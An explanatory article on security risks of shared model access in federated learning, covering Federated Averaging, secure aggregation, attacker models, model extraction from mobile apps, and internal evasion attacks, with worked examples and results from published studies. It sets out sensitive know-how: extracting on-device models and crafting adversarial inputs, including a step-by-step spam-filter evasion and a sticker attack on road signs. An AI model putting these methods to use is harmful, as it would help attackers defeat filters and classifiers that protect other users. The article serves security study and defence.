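# Security risks of shared model access in federated learning on edge devices

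## How devices train a model together, and what each one receives

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many devices or organisations that hold it. Each phone, sensor, vehicle or hospital server trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes to the model. A central server averages these changes and sends out the improved model, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds or thousands of times. Google researchers introduced the method in 2016 for mobile phones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) later widened the definition to include companies and hospitals. Under this definition, several parties, called participants or clients, solve a learning problem together under the coordination of a server. Each party keeps its raw data and sends only updates meant for immediate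 combination.

Federated learning keeps the data on each device and sends the model there. Each participant receives a working copy of the model. In ordinary centralised training, the model stays inside the operator's data centre at least until release.

### What a participant computes

The model is a function whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine what output it returns for a given input. For example, the input might be the words typed so far, and the output a guess at the next word. Anyone who has the parameters and knows the function's structure can run the model, copy it, or work out how it responds to any input.

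Training needs a measure of error. The loss is a number that grows as the model's outputs move away from the right answers, averaged over the training examples. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. To improve the model, the training program moves every parameter a little way against its gradient:

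w ← w − η ∇F(w)

Here w stands for the parameters, F for the loss on the participant's own data, ∇F for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The participant's model update is the difference between the parameters it ends with and the parameters it received.

### One round of Federated Averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced Federated Averaging, which became the field's standard procedure. It remains the most common way of combining updates, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers.

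1. The server selects some of the available participants at random. A phone typically counts as available only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. Each selected participant downloads the current global model and a program for training it.
3. The participant splits its data into small batches and takes one gradient step per batch, going through the whole dataset once or several times.
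4. It uploads the resulting parameters, or the update, which amounts to the same thing because the server knows the starting point. It also reports how many training examples it used.
5. The server averages the results. A participant with n_k examples, out of n in the whole round, gets the weight n_k/n.
6. The average becomes the new global model, and the server broadcasts it to the participants of the next round.

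A training round can be followed by hand with a two-parameter model that predicts a number y from a number x as a·x + b. The global model starts the round at a = 1, b = 0. The loss on each example is half the squared error, where the error is the prediction minus the true value, so the gradient with respect to (a, b) is (error × x, error). Three participants each take one step with a learning rate of 0.1.

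| Participant | Its examples (x, y) | Average gradient | Parameters (a, b) after training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | (−2, −2) | (1.2, 0.2) | 1/4 |
| B | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (0.8, −0.1) | 1/4 |
| C | (1, 2) and (3, 6) | (−5, −2) | (1.5, 0.2) | 1/2 |

For A, the model predicts 1 where the truth is 3. The error is −2, the gradient is (−2, −2), and a step of 0.1 against it raises both parameters by 0.2. The server then computes:

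a = ¼ × 1.2 + ¼ × 0.8 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.25

b = ¼ × 0.2 + ¼ × (−0.1) + ½ × 0.2 = 0.125

The new global model is (1.25, 0.125). Its loss averaged over all four examples is about 1.27, down from 1.875. B's own loss rises from 0.5 to about 1.32, because its example pulls the model the other way and carries only a quarter of the weight. Real participants' data differ in the same way, since one person's typing or photographs seldom resemble the population's.

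Every device in a round has to download the same model in step 2, because averaging the trained models relies on a common starting point. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The average was a poor model when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone.

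### Why the training moves to the devices

One reason to send the model to devices instead of collecting their data is that it can mean transferring less data. A model with five million parameters takes about 20 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, while the photographs on a single phone can run to gigabytes. Another reason is privacy. What people type includes passwords and private messages, and McMahan and colleagues argued that an operator should not collect such material merely to train a model. An update can never contain more information than the data behind it, and usually contains much less. This does not guarantee privacy, as Avent and colleagues stress, because someone who knows the previous model and one participant's update can sometimes work out a training example.

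Connectivity matters too, because phones are often offline or on slow links. A phone can do its local training without a connection and needs one only to fetch the model and return the result. Federated Averaging exploits this by spending more computation on each device in order to save rounds. In a next-word prediction experiment with more than 500,000 simulated participants, built from public social-network posts, McMahan and colleagues reached 10.5% accuracy in 35 rounds. A version that took only one gradient step per round needed 820. (The comparison is between two federated methods; it does not measure federated against centralised training.)

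### Many phones or a few institutions

In the cross-device setting, the participants are very large numbers of phones or other small devices. Avent and colleagues give typical orders of magnitude of one million to ten billion devices in the population, 50 to 5,000 devices per round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Each device will probably take part in a training task at most once. For example, if an operator has ten million phones and selects a thousand at random in each of a thousand rounds, only about one phone in ten receives the model during training, and most of those receive only one version.

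The cross-silo setting has perhaps 2 to 100 participants, usually organisations such as hospitals or banks. They are almost always available, can keep records from one round to the next, and may each take part in every round. A participant can therefore collect the global model from every round.

Google's Gboard keyboard is a large cross-device deployment. Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Synthetic and federated* that every production Gboard language model trained on user data used federated learning with differential privacy, which adds noise to set a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result. These small models predict the next word, suggest completions, and support typing by sliding a finger across the keys. They have to be small because phones have limited memory and processing power. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Federated Learning in Practice*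 that this was the main bottleneck, and that practical systems could reliably train only models with millions of parameters.

The Cancer AI Alliance, whose founding centres are Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins, is a cross-silo case. In the design described in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Joins Cancer AI Alliance* (2024), each centre keeps its own data, models travel to that data, and the alliance combines the results. Dana-Farber has since announced the launch of the federated platform. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Launch Projects Under the Cancer AI Alliance* (2025) reports eight projects, with dozens of models planned within a year on questions from predicting how patients respond to treatment to understanding rare cancers. According to Fred Hutch (2026), its researchers are still testing whether the platform speeds up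 cancer research.

Peer-to-peer learning uses no server. Each participant trains its own copy of the model and averages parameters directly with a few neighbours. There is no single global model, although the copies should gradually converge.

### Who sees what

The table describes a round with a server and no extra protection. It follows the roles that Avent and colleagues distinguish and the list of attackers' options in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026).

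| | Server | Participant | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global model | Sees every version | Sees the version in each round it joins | Sees none, short of intercepting traffic |
| Individual updates | Sees all of them | Sees only its own | Sees none, short of intercepting traffic |
| Combined update | Sees it every round | Can compute it from two successive global models | Sees none, short of intercepting traffic |
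| Raw training data | Sees none | Sees only its own | Sees none |
| What it can change | The global model and the averaging | Its own data, training and update | Nothing, short of tampering with traffic |

"Participant" here means whoever controls the device, who may not be its owner. The person typing on a phone doesn't see the training process. Avent and colleagues define the relevant party as someone with root access (full administrative control), which a person may have by design or gain by breaking in. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that even the device's owner is not supposed to be able to read, may limit what the participant can see.

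The copies that phones receive during a training round are temporary and make no predictions for the user. After training ends, the operator tests the finished model and releases it separately, in some cases to hundreds of millions of devices. Anyone with full control of one of these devices can then read the finished model, even if they never joined a round.

### Hiding single updates from the server

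The weak point in the privacy argument is that the server sees individual updates, as the worked round shows. A's update was (0.2, 0.2). The server knows the learning rate, so it divides by −0.1 and recovers the gradient, (−2, −2). The second entry is A's error, and the first entry divided by the second is A's x, which is 1. The old model predicted 1 for that x, with an error of −2, so A's y must have been 3, and the server now has A's entire dataset. This calculation requires a participant with one example and one training step; C's two examples are harder to separate. Larger models also leak data. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, point out that common language models have parameters tied to single words, whose gradient is non-zero only if the user typed that word. The server can therefore read the user's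 recent vocabulary from the non-zero entries.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but no single update. In the simplest version described by Bonawitz and colleagues, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. In the worked round, the changes to parameter a, each multiplied by the participant's number of examples, are 0.2 for A, −0.2 for B and 1.0 for C. Suppose A and B share the mask 5, A and C share the mask 3, and B and C share the mask 7.

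- A sends 0.2 + 5 + 3 = 8.2
- B sends −0.2 − 5 + 7 = 1.8
- C sends 1.0 − 3 − 7 = −9.0

The three numbers add up to 1.0, the correct total, and dividing by the four examples gives the change of 0.25 that the server needs. In the real protocol, the participants draw the masks uniformly from a large range of integers and do the sums with wrap-around, so each message on its own looks random. The full version also still works if up to a third of the participants drop out midway, which would otherwise leave uncancelled masks in the sum. Google has used secure aggregation in training Gboard models, according to Daly and colleagues.

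Secure aggregation restricts what the server learns about participants, but they still receive the global model exactly as before.

### Describing an attacker

Security research classifies attackers partly by what they know. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls an attacker "white-box" if it has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, "black-box" if it has little or no knowledge but can perhaps query the model, and "grey-box" if it falls in between. By these definitions, a federated participant is a grey-box attacker, because it has the parameters but not the other participants' data. Avent and colleagues use "white-box" for access to the model alone, which suits federated learning better. Under this usage, a white-box attacker knows the victim's model fully, a grey-box attacker knows part of it or a related model, and a black-box attacker can at most query it. Raj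 and colleagues describe attackers who progress from black-box to white-box knowledge over the rounds, but a participant hardly needs to, because one download gives it all the parameters of that round's model.

Participants differ in how they behave as well as in what they know. An honest-but-curious participant follows the protocol but inspects everything it receives and tries to learn more than it should. A malicious participant may also depart from the protocol, such as by training on false data or sending an invented update. The same terms apply to servers. A defence that works against honest-but-curious parties may not work against malicious ones. The 2016 secure aggregation paper, for example, assumes that participants follow the protocol and leaves malicious ones to later work.

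Attacks also differ in timing. In a poisoning attack, the attacker supplies data or updates during training that make the global model worse or plant chosen behaviour in it. NIST notes that the direct form, in which the attacker manipulates the model's parameters and not just its data, is most prevalent in federated learning and in software supply chains. It is prevalent in federated learning because participants routinely send in model updates. In an evasion attack, the attacker slightly alters an input during use so that the trained model misjudges it. Attackers can try to extract information about the training data at either time, since a participant holds versions of the model well before the operator releases one.

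## What access to the shared model allows, and what it does not

Read access lets a participant inspect the parameters, internal values and gradients of the model on its own device. Write access lets it change the global model by submitting updates. A participant that keeps copies of the model from several rounds can also work out things that no single copy reveals. The worked round above, in which A, B and C moved a two-parameter model from (1, 0) to (1.25, 0.125), illustrates these differences.

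With a copy of the model, A can run it on any input, as often as it likes, without anyone else knowing. A can also compute a gradient that is not needed for training: the rate at which the output changes as the input changes, with the parameters fixed. In this model that rate is a, so A knows that raising x by 0.1 raises the prediction by 0.1 on its own device and on B's and C's. For a photograph, the same calculation gives one number per pixel, from which A can tell which small changes to the picture would change the output most.

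If A also receives the next version, (1.25, 0.125), it can subtract the old version to get the combined update, (0.25, 0.125). A's own update was (0.2, 0.2), so if A knows that its weight was a quarter, it can calculate that it contributed (0.05, 0.05) and that the remaining (0.20, 0.075) came from B and C together. A can't separate B's share from C's, but in a round with only two participants, the remainder would be exactly the other participant's weighted update. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because the subtraction uses only global models.

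A writes to the model by sending an update, which the server includes in the average with a weight of a quarter. To make the new a 0.1 higher than it would otherwise be, A has to send a value 0.4 higher. It can't set the result exactly, because it doesn't know what B and C will send.

An honest-but-curious participant only reads the shared model. However, someone who types on a phone or holds objects in front of a roadside camera can influence the training data, and so the update, without inspecting any parameters. Avent and colleagues suspect that far more participants could tamper with data this way than could forge updates directly, especially in the cross-device setting.

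### What control of a device gives

Avent and colleagues sort attackers by the point at which they get in:

| Point of access | Attacker | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| A participant's device | Someone with root access, by design or after breaking in | If honest-but-curious, inspect everything the server sends in the rounds the device joins, including the global model. If malicious, also tamper with training. |
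| The server | Someone with root access to it | If honest-but-curious, inspect everything participants send, including updates, in every round. If malicious, also tamper with training. |
| The results of training | Engineers and analysts | Possibly inspect several results, such as series of global models from training runs with different settings. |
| The released model | Everyone else | On a partly compromised device, query the model (black-box access). On a fully compromised device, read its parameters (white-box access). |

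An attacker's access to the released model depends on how deeply the device is compromised. A malicious app might be able to query a phone's model and record the outputs even though the operating system blocks it from the model's file and memory. An attacker with root access can read the parameters directly. Avent and colleagues point out that attackers can in many cases reconstruct a model's parameters from its outputs alone, which narrows the difference between the two kinds of access. During training, this difference hardly arises on phones, because an app without root access normally can't query a model until the operator releases one.

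Even with root access to a phone, an attacker gets the current model only in the rounds that the phone joins. Avent and colleagues call this "stale whitebox" access, meaning that the attacker can inspect only an outdated version of the model. Full white-box access during training requires control of either a cross-silo participant or a large pool of phones that the server is likely to select.

### The argument, premise by premise

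The case that shared access is dangerous to everyone rests on a short argument:

1. Local training needs the model's parameters on the device.
2. Whoever controls a device can read the parameters on it.
3. The other participants use the same parameters.
4. So one bad participant has exact knowledge of the model that all the others rely on.

Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments*, conjecture an attack in which one participant copies the model from its device's working memory and uses the copy to design stickers that make the model misread road signs. The participant then puts the stickers on real signs, where they fool other vehicles running the same model. Because the attacker follows the protocol throughout, a server that screens updates would not detect the attack.

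### Local training needs the parameters

In ordinary training, a device needs access to the current model almost by definition. Its gradient depends on its error, which it can't calculate without the model's predictions. In a network with many layers, the gradient for an early layer also depends on the parameters of later layers. An operator can limit the device's access to readable parameters by sending them in an encrypted form that still permits arithmetic, or by sending them into a trusted execution environment. Both methods take a lot of computing resources for large models, and many phones lack suitable hardware.

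In Federated Averaging, each participant receives the full model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a recent review by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), says instead that federated learning makes theft of the full model much harder because it splits the model among many participants and protects it with aggregation protocols. But the review's own background section describes the server sending the global model back to all the nodes, and secure aggregation hides only the updates. The claim would fit designs that send each participant only part of a model, which exist but are not the usual case.

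### Whoever controls the device can read them

Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, object to the argument on practical grounds. They grant that every participant ideally has access to the global model, but point out that real applications add further protection around local training. In their example, Google's Gboard, a person takes part by installing an app that runs the training internally and encrypts its communication with the server. To get the model, an attacker would have to break into the app or intercept and decrypt its traffic, which they consider impractical. They therefore study an attacker that never reads the shared model and instead trains a substitute on its own data.

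Encryption and app sandboxing keep ordinary users from reading the shared model, but they are much weaker against someone who sets out to get it. Encrypting the traffic stops outsiders from reading the model in transit, but the training program on the phone has to decrypt the parameters before it can use them. The sandbox depends on the operating system to keep other programs out of the app's files and memory, and an owner with root access can bypass it.

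In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey), Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) consider attacks on a running model practical when attackers use their own specially prepared devices, and more demanding when the target is another person's phone. A participant who wants the shared model only needs to attack their own phone.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examines how well Android apps protect the machine-learning models inside them. Only about 60% of machine-learning apps had any protection. Among protected apps that encrypt their models, the researchers could trigger the machine-learning functions of 29, and they extracted models from 18 of these using what they describe as an unsophisticated attack on memory. The apps decrypted their models to run them and often left the decrypted copy in memory afterwards. About 300 other apps used the same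 models with the same protection. The researchers contacted 12 major vendors, including Google. Five replied, and two of these knew what a leak could do but had no good solution.

Later work is larger and more automated. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) analysed about 210,000 Android apps in their *SoK* and extracted some 16,500 models. Tsiatsikas and colleagues also report that the tool DeMistify extracted models from popular apps and got them running again for 1,250 of the 1,511 apps tested. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) extracted the model from an Android system service that detects sensitive images and used it to evade detection.

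The same literature also reports many failures. Techniques that recover models from memory or from physical traces worked on the test bench, but Nayan and colleagues found that they often failed on real apps. Huang and colleagues call model stealing "far from trivial", since developers may use their own encryption and model formats. All of this evidence also concerns finished models that apps use to make predictions, rather than models still being trained. Tsiatsikas and colleagues excluded federated training from their review, and Huang and colleagues left on-device training to future research. A training copy is harder to capture in one respect, since it exists only while the phone is taking part in a round, but the attacker can leave the prepared phone charging on wi-fi and wait for a round.

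Li and colleagues' objection is also strongest for phones. Many other edge devices, such as cameras, sensors and vehicles, spend years in places where an attacker can open them. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that physical access, or privileged access to the software, is enough to copy a complete model from a device's storage. An attacker nearby can also infer parts of a model's structure by measuring a chip's power use or timing while it runs the model. The objection mostly does not apply to cross-silo training, because a hospital that runs its own servers normally gives its administrators root access.

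An attacker can extract the shared model from an edge device, though the effort required varies with the device. Encapsulation increases that effort and probably keeps out nearly everyone who is merely curious. The risk remains even if encapsulation rarely fails, because one successful extraction yields a perfect digital copy.

### The others use the same parameters

A device's copy of the shared model is exact within a round but becomes approximate once training moves on. A phone that took part in round 300 of 1,000 holds a version that nobody will use when training ends, and how well an attack prepared on that version works against the new one has to be tested.

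The operator's release process can further separate the model a device trains from the one users run. According to Avent and colleagues, engineers typically train several variants of a model at once, with different structures or settings, and release only good candidates. They may then run the new model on some devices and its predecessor on others to compare them. A phone may therefore train a variant that never reaches any user. Some systems also fine-tune the released model on each user's data, so its parameters differ slightly between devices. In these cases the attacker has only grey-box knowledge.

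When the parameters match exactly, an attacker with the shared model knows how every other participant's copy would respond to a given input. But the attacker doesn't know what inputs those participants will encounter, and can't supply inputs to them just by having the model. Huang and colleagues stress this limit for phones, whose users ordinarily control what the camera or microphone picks up, and they consider control over a victim's inputs a strong and less practical assumption. Supplying inputs is easier when the target is a vehicle reading road signs on a public street or a filter that has to accept messages from strangers. Read access also doesn't include the other participants' raw data, although the parameters may carry traces of it.

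### Comparison with a model that users merely install

Much of this would be true without federated learning. If a company trains a model in its own data centre and ships it inside an app, anyone who controls a phone with the app can try to extract the finished model. Avent and colleagues write that how an operator deploys a model is largely independent of how it trained the model, and that federated learning mainly adds new opportunities for attack during training.

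| | Central training, model stays on a server | Central training, model installed on devices | Federated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model | Users can only query it | Whoever controls a device can read it | Same as central training, depending on where the operator deploys it |
| Versions from during training | Stay with the operator | Stay with the operator | Each participant gets those of its rounds |
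| Ability to compute gradients | None on the user's side | Usually stripped out, though attackers can often restore it | Present, because training needs it |
| Influence on training | Through any data the user supplies | Through any data the user supplies | Through data and through updates |

An attacker who receives the intermediate versions of the model can subtract one from another to see how the model changed between rounds. The attacker also gets these versions before the release, which leaves time to prepare. Even if the operator plans to keep the final model private, every participant in the last round starts from a version that is only one averaging step away from it.

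The ability to compute gradients gives a federated participant a limited advantage, because a determined attacker with an installed model can usually gain the same ability by converting the model. Formats for phone apps usually leave out back-propagation, the procedure that computes gradients by working backwards through the model's layers, but a tool called REOM can restore it. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, REOM converted 92.6% of 244 models from real apps into a form with working gradients. Attacks that used the gradients then succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for attacks without them.

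Federated and centralized training differ most in write access. Users of a centrally trained system may supply false training data, but Avent and colleagues observe that such an attacker typically has to supply it once, before training begins. A participant that joins many rounds of federated training can check how the model changed after its last update and adjust the next one.

The added risk of letting participants read the model's parameters depends on how the operator would otherwise have deployed it. If the operator would have kept the model behind an online service, federated training lets participants read a model they could only have queried. If the operator was going to install the model on hundreds of millions of phones anyway, several million training participants add little to the number of people who could extract the finished version.

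### How reading and writing scale

Suppose a round has 1,000 participants and each has a 0.1% chance of being under an attacker's control. (The rate is an assumption for illustration, not a measurement.) If the compromises are independent of one another, the chance that all 1,000 devices are clean is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times. So:

P(at least one compromised) = 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 1 − 0.368 = 0.632

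The chance that at least one hostile participant can read the whole model in a given round is about 63%. A second hostile participant in the same round would learn nothing more about the parameters. A participant's ability to change the model, however, depends on its weight in the average. If all participants have the same amount of data, each contributes a thousandth of the average. An attacker would need to control ten participants in the same round to contribute even 1%, and the chance of having ten or more is about one in nine million.

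| Participants in the round | Chance of at least one hostile reader | Weight of one writer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1/10 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1/100 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1/1,000 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 1/10,000 |

As more participants join, it becomes nearly certain that at least one hostile participant can read the model, while each participant's weight in the average becomes nearly negligible. The expected hostile share of the average stays at 0.1% throughout. This explains why, as Avent and colleagues say, an attacker with one client may be insignificant in cross-device training but have enormous impact among a few institutions. However, a participant can make up for its small weight by sending an update 1,000 times the normal size, unless the server limits the size of updates.

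Independence is a strong assumption, since devices of the same make share software flaws. If the 1,000 participants instead come in ten batches of 100 identical devices, and a flaw exposes either a whole batch or none of it, a 0.1% chance per batch leaves each device as likely to be compromised as before. The chance of at least one hostile reader falls to about 1%, but each compromised batch gives the attacker 100 devices and control over a tenth of the weight in the average.

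The calculation also assumes that phones are compromised by chance, but an attacker can enrol its own. In the earlier example of ten million phones and 1,000 rounds, where about one phone in ten takes part, an attacker with 20 phones has about an 86% chance of receiving at least one version of the model. Avent and colleagues warn that a dishonest server could raise the attacker's chance much further by favouring devices it knows to be compromised or by creating fake ones.

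Collecting every version of the model from phones is much harder. An attacker who controlled 0.1% of that fleet, or 10,000 phones, would receive the model in about 63% of the rounds, by the same calculation as before. Collecting even half of the versions would take about 6,900 phones. A hospital that trains in every round of a cross-silo federation receives all of them on one machine.

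## Attacking other participants with inputs tested on one's own copy

A participant in federated learning can use its own copy of the shared model to work out slight changes to an input that will make the other participants' copies misclassify it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023) called this an internal evasion attack, and they believe they were the first to measure it. The attack is internal because the attacker took part in training the model.

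During training, the attacker can use real data, send honest updates and keep the model it receives. Later it alters an input until its own copy gives the wrong answer, then uses that input against another participant. Unlike poisoning, this leaves no trace in the updates. Kim and colleagues point out that neither the server nor the other participants can detect the attack during training, because the attacker can do the whole calculation on its own device afterwards. The attack also doesn't need a backdoor planted in the model.

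Surveys do not always make this distinction. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) notes that evasion is sometimes misclassified as data poisoning because both involve manipulated data. Raj and colleagues describe the internal evasion attack as manipulating internal training data, which does not fit Kim and colleagues' definition.

Two scenarios illustrate the attack, though neither is a reported incident. In the first, from Kim and colleagues, many email users train a spam filter together. One of them rewrites a message until it passes his own copy of the filter, then sends it to the others. The second scenario is the road-sign attack with stickers described earlier.

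### Finding a change that flips the decision

An evasion attack raises the loss by changing the input while the parameters stay fixed, unlike training, which changes the parameters to lower the loss. The attack uses the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which gives how fast the loss changes as each number in the input increases.

Projected gradient descent, the method that Kim and colleagues use, repeats one small step:

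x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y)) )

Here x_t is the input after t steps, y is its correct label, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every number in the input moves by α up or down. The projection Π then pulls the result back if it has moved too far from the original input. The permitted distance is the perturbation budget, which keeps the change small enough to escape notice. (Despite its name, the method climbs the loss when an attacker uses it.)

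A small spam filter shows one step. Suppose the filter describes each message by three numbers between 0 and 1: x₁ for talk of prizes, x₂ for similarity to the recipient's earlier mail, and x₃ for the share of capital letters. It computes

score = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.5

and marks the message as spam if the score is above zero. A message with values (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) scores 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the filter catches it. With the usual loss for such a classifier, ln(1 + e^(−score)) for a message that really is spam, the input gradient is about −0.40 times the weights, or (−0.80, 0.40, −0.20). Its signs are (−1, +1, −1). The attacker takes a step of 0.15 in those directions and gets (0.45, 0.55, 0.05), which scores 0.9 − 0.55 + 0.025 − 0.5 = −0.125. The filter now lets the message through.

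No single feature moved far, but the score fell by 0.15 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.525 because all three moved in the harmful direction at once. Images contain many more numbers that an attacker can change. Even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe the best-known case, in which an image classifier labelled a slightly altered picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

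One step was enough here because the input gradient of a linear filter has the same direction at every input. In a deep network, the direction changes as the input changes, so the attacker recalculates it after each step. The experiments below commonly use ten steps.

### When the victim's model is not quite the same

If the victim runs the same filter, the altered message also scores −0.125 on the victim's device. The attacker therefore knows the result from private testing before sending the message, and the victim sees no failed attempts.

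Suppose another participant's filter has weights of (1.5, 0.4, 0.9) and a constant of −0.84. The original message scores 0.4 on this filter too. The altered message scores 0.10 and is still classified as spam, because the attacker raised x₂, which lowers the score on the attacker's own filter but raises it on this one. If the attacker had known the victim's weights, a step of the same size would have lowered the score by 0.42, to −0.02, and the message would have passed.

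Transferability is the extent to which an adversarial example made on one model also fools another. Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, relate it to the angle between the two models' input gradients. For a small change of length ε, the victim's loss rises by approximately

ε × cos(angle between the gradients) × (length of the victim's input gradient)

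The cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients is 1 when the gradients point the same way, as they do for identical models. For the two spam filters it is about 0.74, so an attack prepared on the first filter affects the second about 74% as much as an attack of the same length prepared on the second.

Ordinary differences between participants do little to stop the attack. In *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied FedProx, a variant of Federated Averaging that penalizes local models for moving far from the global one. Each participant uses the model it has trained locally, and the attacker knows only its own. The researchers proved an upper limit on the gap between an adversarial example's loss on the attacker's model and its loss on the victim's. Both models start each round from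 the same global model, so they differ only because of local training. The limit therefore depends on the number of local steps, the size of the gradients and the difference between the two participants' mixes of classes.

This limit implies that attacks will transfer well between participants with similar data, but it doesn't guarantee that participants with unusual data are protected. In experiments on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (photographed house numbers), the loss gap grew with the difference in data, with rank correlations of over 0.4 and 0.5. But without a defence, accuracy under attack stayed below 1% even when the participants' data were uneven.

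### How much an insider gains over an outsider

An attacker outside the federation can still train a substitute model and hope that its adversarial examples also fool the shared model. Kim and colleagues measured how much better an insider does. They divided the datasets CIFAR-10, Celeba (celebrity portraits) and Fake News (articles to classify as real or fake) unevenly among 40 participants.

The study compared three training methods. Federated Averaging gives every participant the same model, while in local training each participant uses only its own data. FedEM is a personalised method in which participants train together but each ends up with a different model. In the insider test, every participant attacked every other with ten steps of projected gradient descent. The outsider used a separate model trained by Federated Averaging from a different random seed.

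The table gives the share of inputs that victims classified correctly.

| Dataset | Training | Clean inputs | Insider attack | Outsider attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Federated Averaging | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| | Local only | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| | FedEM | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Celeba | Federated Averaging | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| | Local only | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| | FedEM | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
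| Fake News | Federated Averaging | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| | Local only | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| | FedEM | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

Under Federated Averaging, the insider reduced accuracy to zero on all three datasets. The insider's attack lowered accuracy by only two percentage points more than the outsider's on CIFAR-10, but by 13 points more on Celeba and 25 more on Fake News. This extra harm comes from having an exact copy of the model rather than the best substitute an outsider can build.

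Kim and colleagues also gave their outsider an unusual advantage, a whole model trained in the same way as the target. A real outsider would have to find its own data and guess the training method, so it would probably do worse. These gaps may therefore understate how much participating helps an attacker.

The Fake News result may overstate the risk. A language model called BERT first turns the text of an article into a list of numbers, which the classifier takes as input. A gradient attack on the classifier changes those numbers, but a forger would still have to write a plausible article that produces the altered numbers. The results also varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 0.32 in clean accuracy under Federated Averaging.

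The locally trained models that look robust in the table were already wrong 62% of the time on CIFAR-10 before any attack. Local training also does not always protect participants. In a test on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the accuracy of locally trained models fell from 0.29 to 0.04 when participants attacked each other.

### Using only one's own data

Li and colleagues study an attacker that behaves honestly throughout training, then trains a substitute model on the data it and any accomplices contributed. The attacker never reads the shared model, so hiding that model would not stop the attack.

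The main experiment (2024) divided CIFAR-10 at random among 100 participants, with 500 training images each, and trained a ResNet50, a standard image network. The reported transfer rate covers images that both models classify correctly but the substitute misclassifies once they are altered, and it gives the share of these that the target also misclassifies. Each value in an image could change by at most 8/255 of the brightness range in total, and a single step of that size would be invisible to most people.

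| Share of participants whose data the attacker holds | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.49% |
| 10% | 57.69% |
| 30% | 83.91% |
| 100% | 68.94% |

The paper's abstract reports an attack rate of over 80% with 3% of the clients' data, far higher than the plain attack in the table achieves. The figure matches a run that used three participants' data and replaced projected gradient descent with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attack methods. However, the paper's introduction gives AutoAttack rates of 81% and 85% for 5% and 7% of participants, so the exact share is uncertain. The attack rate also depends heavily on the quality of the substitute. When the attacker started from a network already trained on a large public image collection and artificially varied its training images, the rate for a single participant rose from about 3% to 36%.

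The attack works less well with all the data than with 30% of it. Li and colleagues suggest that once the substitute has enough data, its training method becomes the main obstacle, because the attacker trained it centrally while the target came from federated training. When they trained the substitute in a simulated federation instead, the transfer rate kept rising with more data and reached 99%. The attacker doesn't need to know how the real federation divided its data, since a different random division worked about as well in four repetitions.

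Small federations are easier targets. With ten participants, data from one attacker gave a transfer rate of over 60%, and data from two gave 90%. A federation of this size is closer to a group of hospitals than to a fleet of phones, though hospitals' data would differ more from one another than the random shares used here.

Li and colleagues also found that federated models resist transferred attacks better than centrally trained models of equal accuracy. They stopped training both kinds of CIFAR-10 model at 90% accuracy, then attacked them with inputs made on a centrally trained substitute. The transfer rate was 72% against the federated model and 91% against the central one. On ImageNet200, a larger set of photographs, the rates were 54% and 83%. Resistance generally increased with more participants, more uneven data and more updates averaged in each round, although two of the measures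 of unevenness showed no significant effect in a smaller network.

This resistance mostly disappears if the attacker also uses federated training. Inputs made with a federated substitute had a transfer rate against the federated model of 99.8% on CIFAR-10 and 95.6% on ImageNet200. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from a mismatch between the two training methods, which an informed attacker can remove. The supporting theory also doesn't directly cover Federated Averaging, which averages the parameters of models that start from the same point. Li and colleagues show that averaging n models divides one part of the error by n, but their proof is for averaging the outputs of independently trained models.

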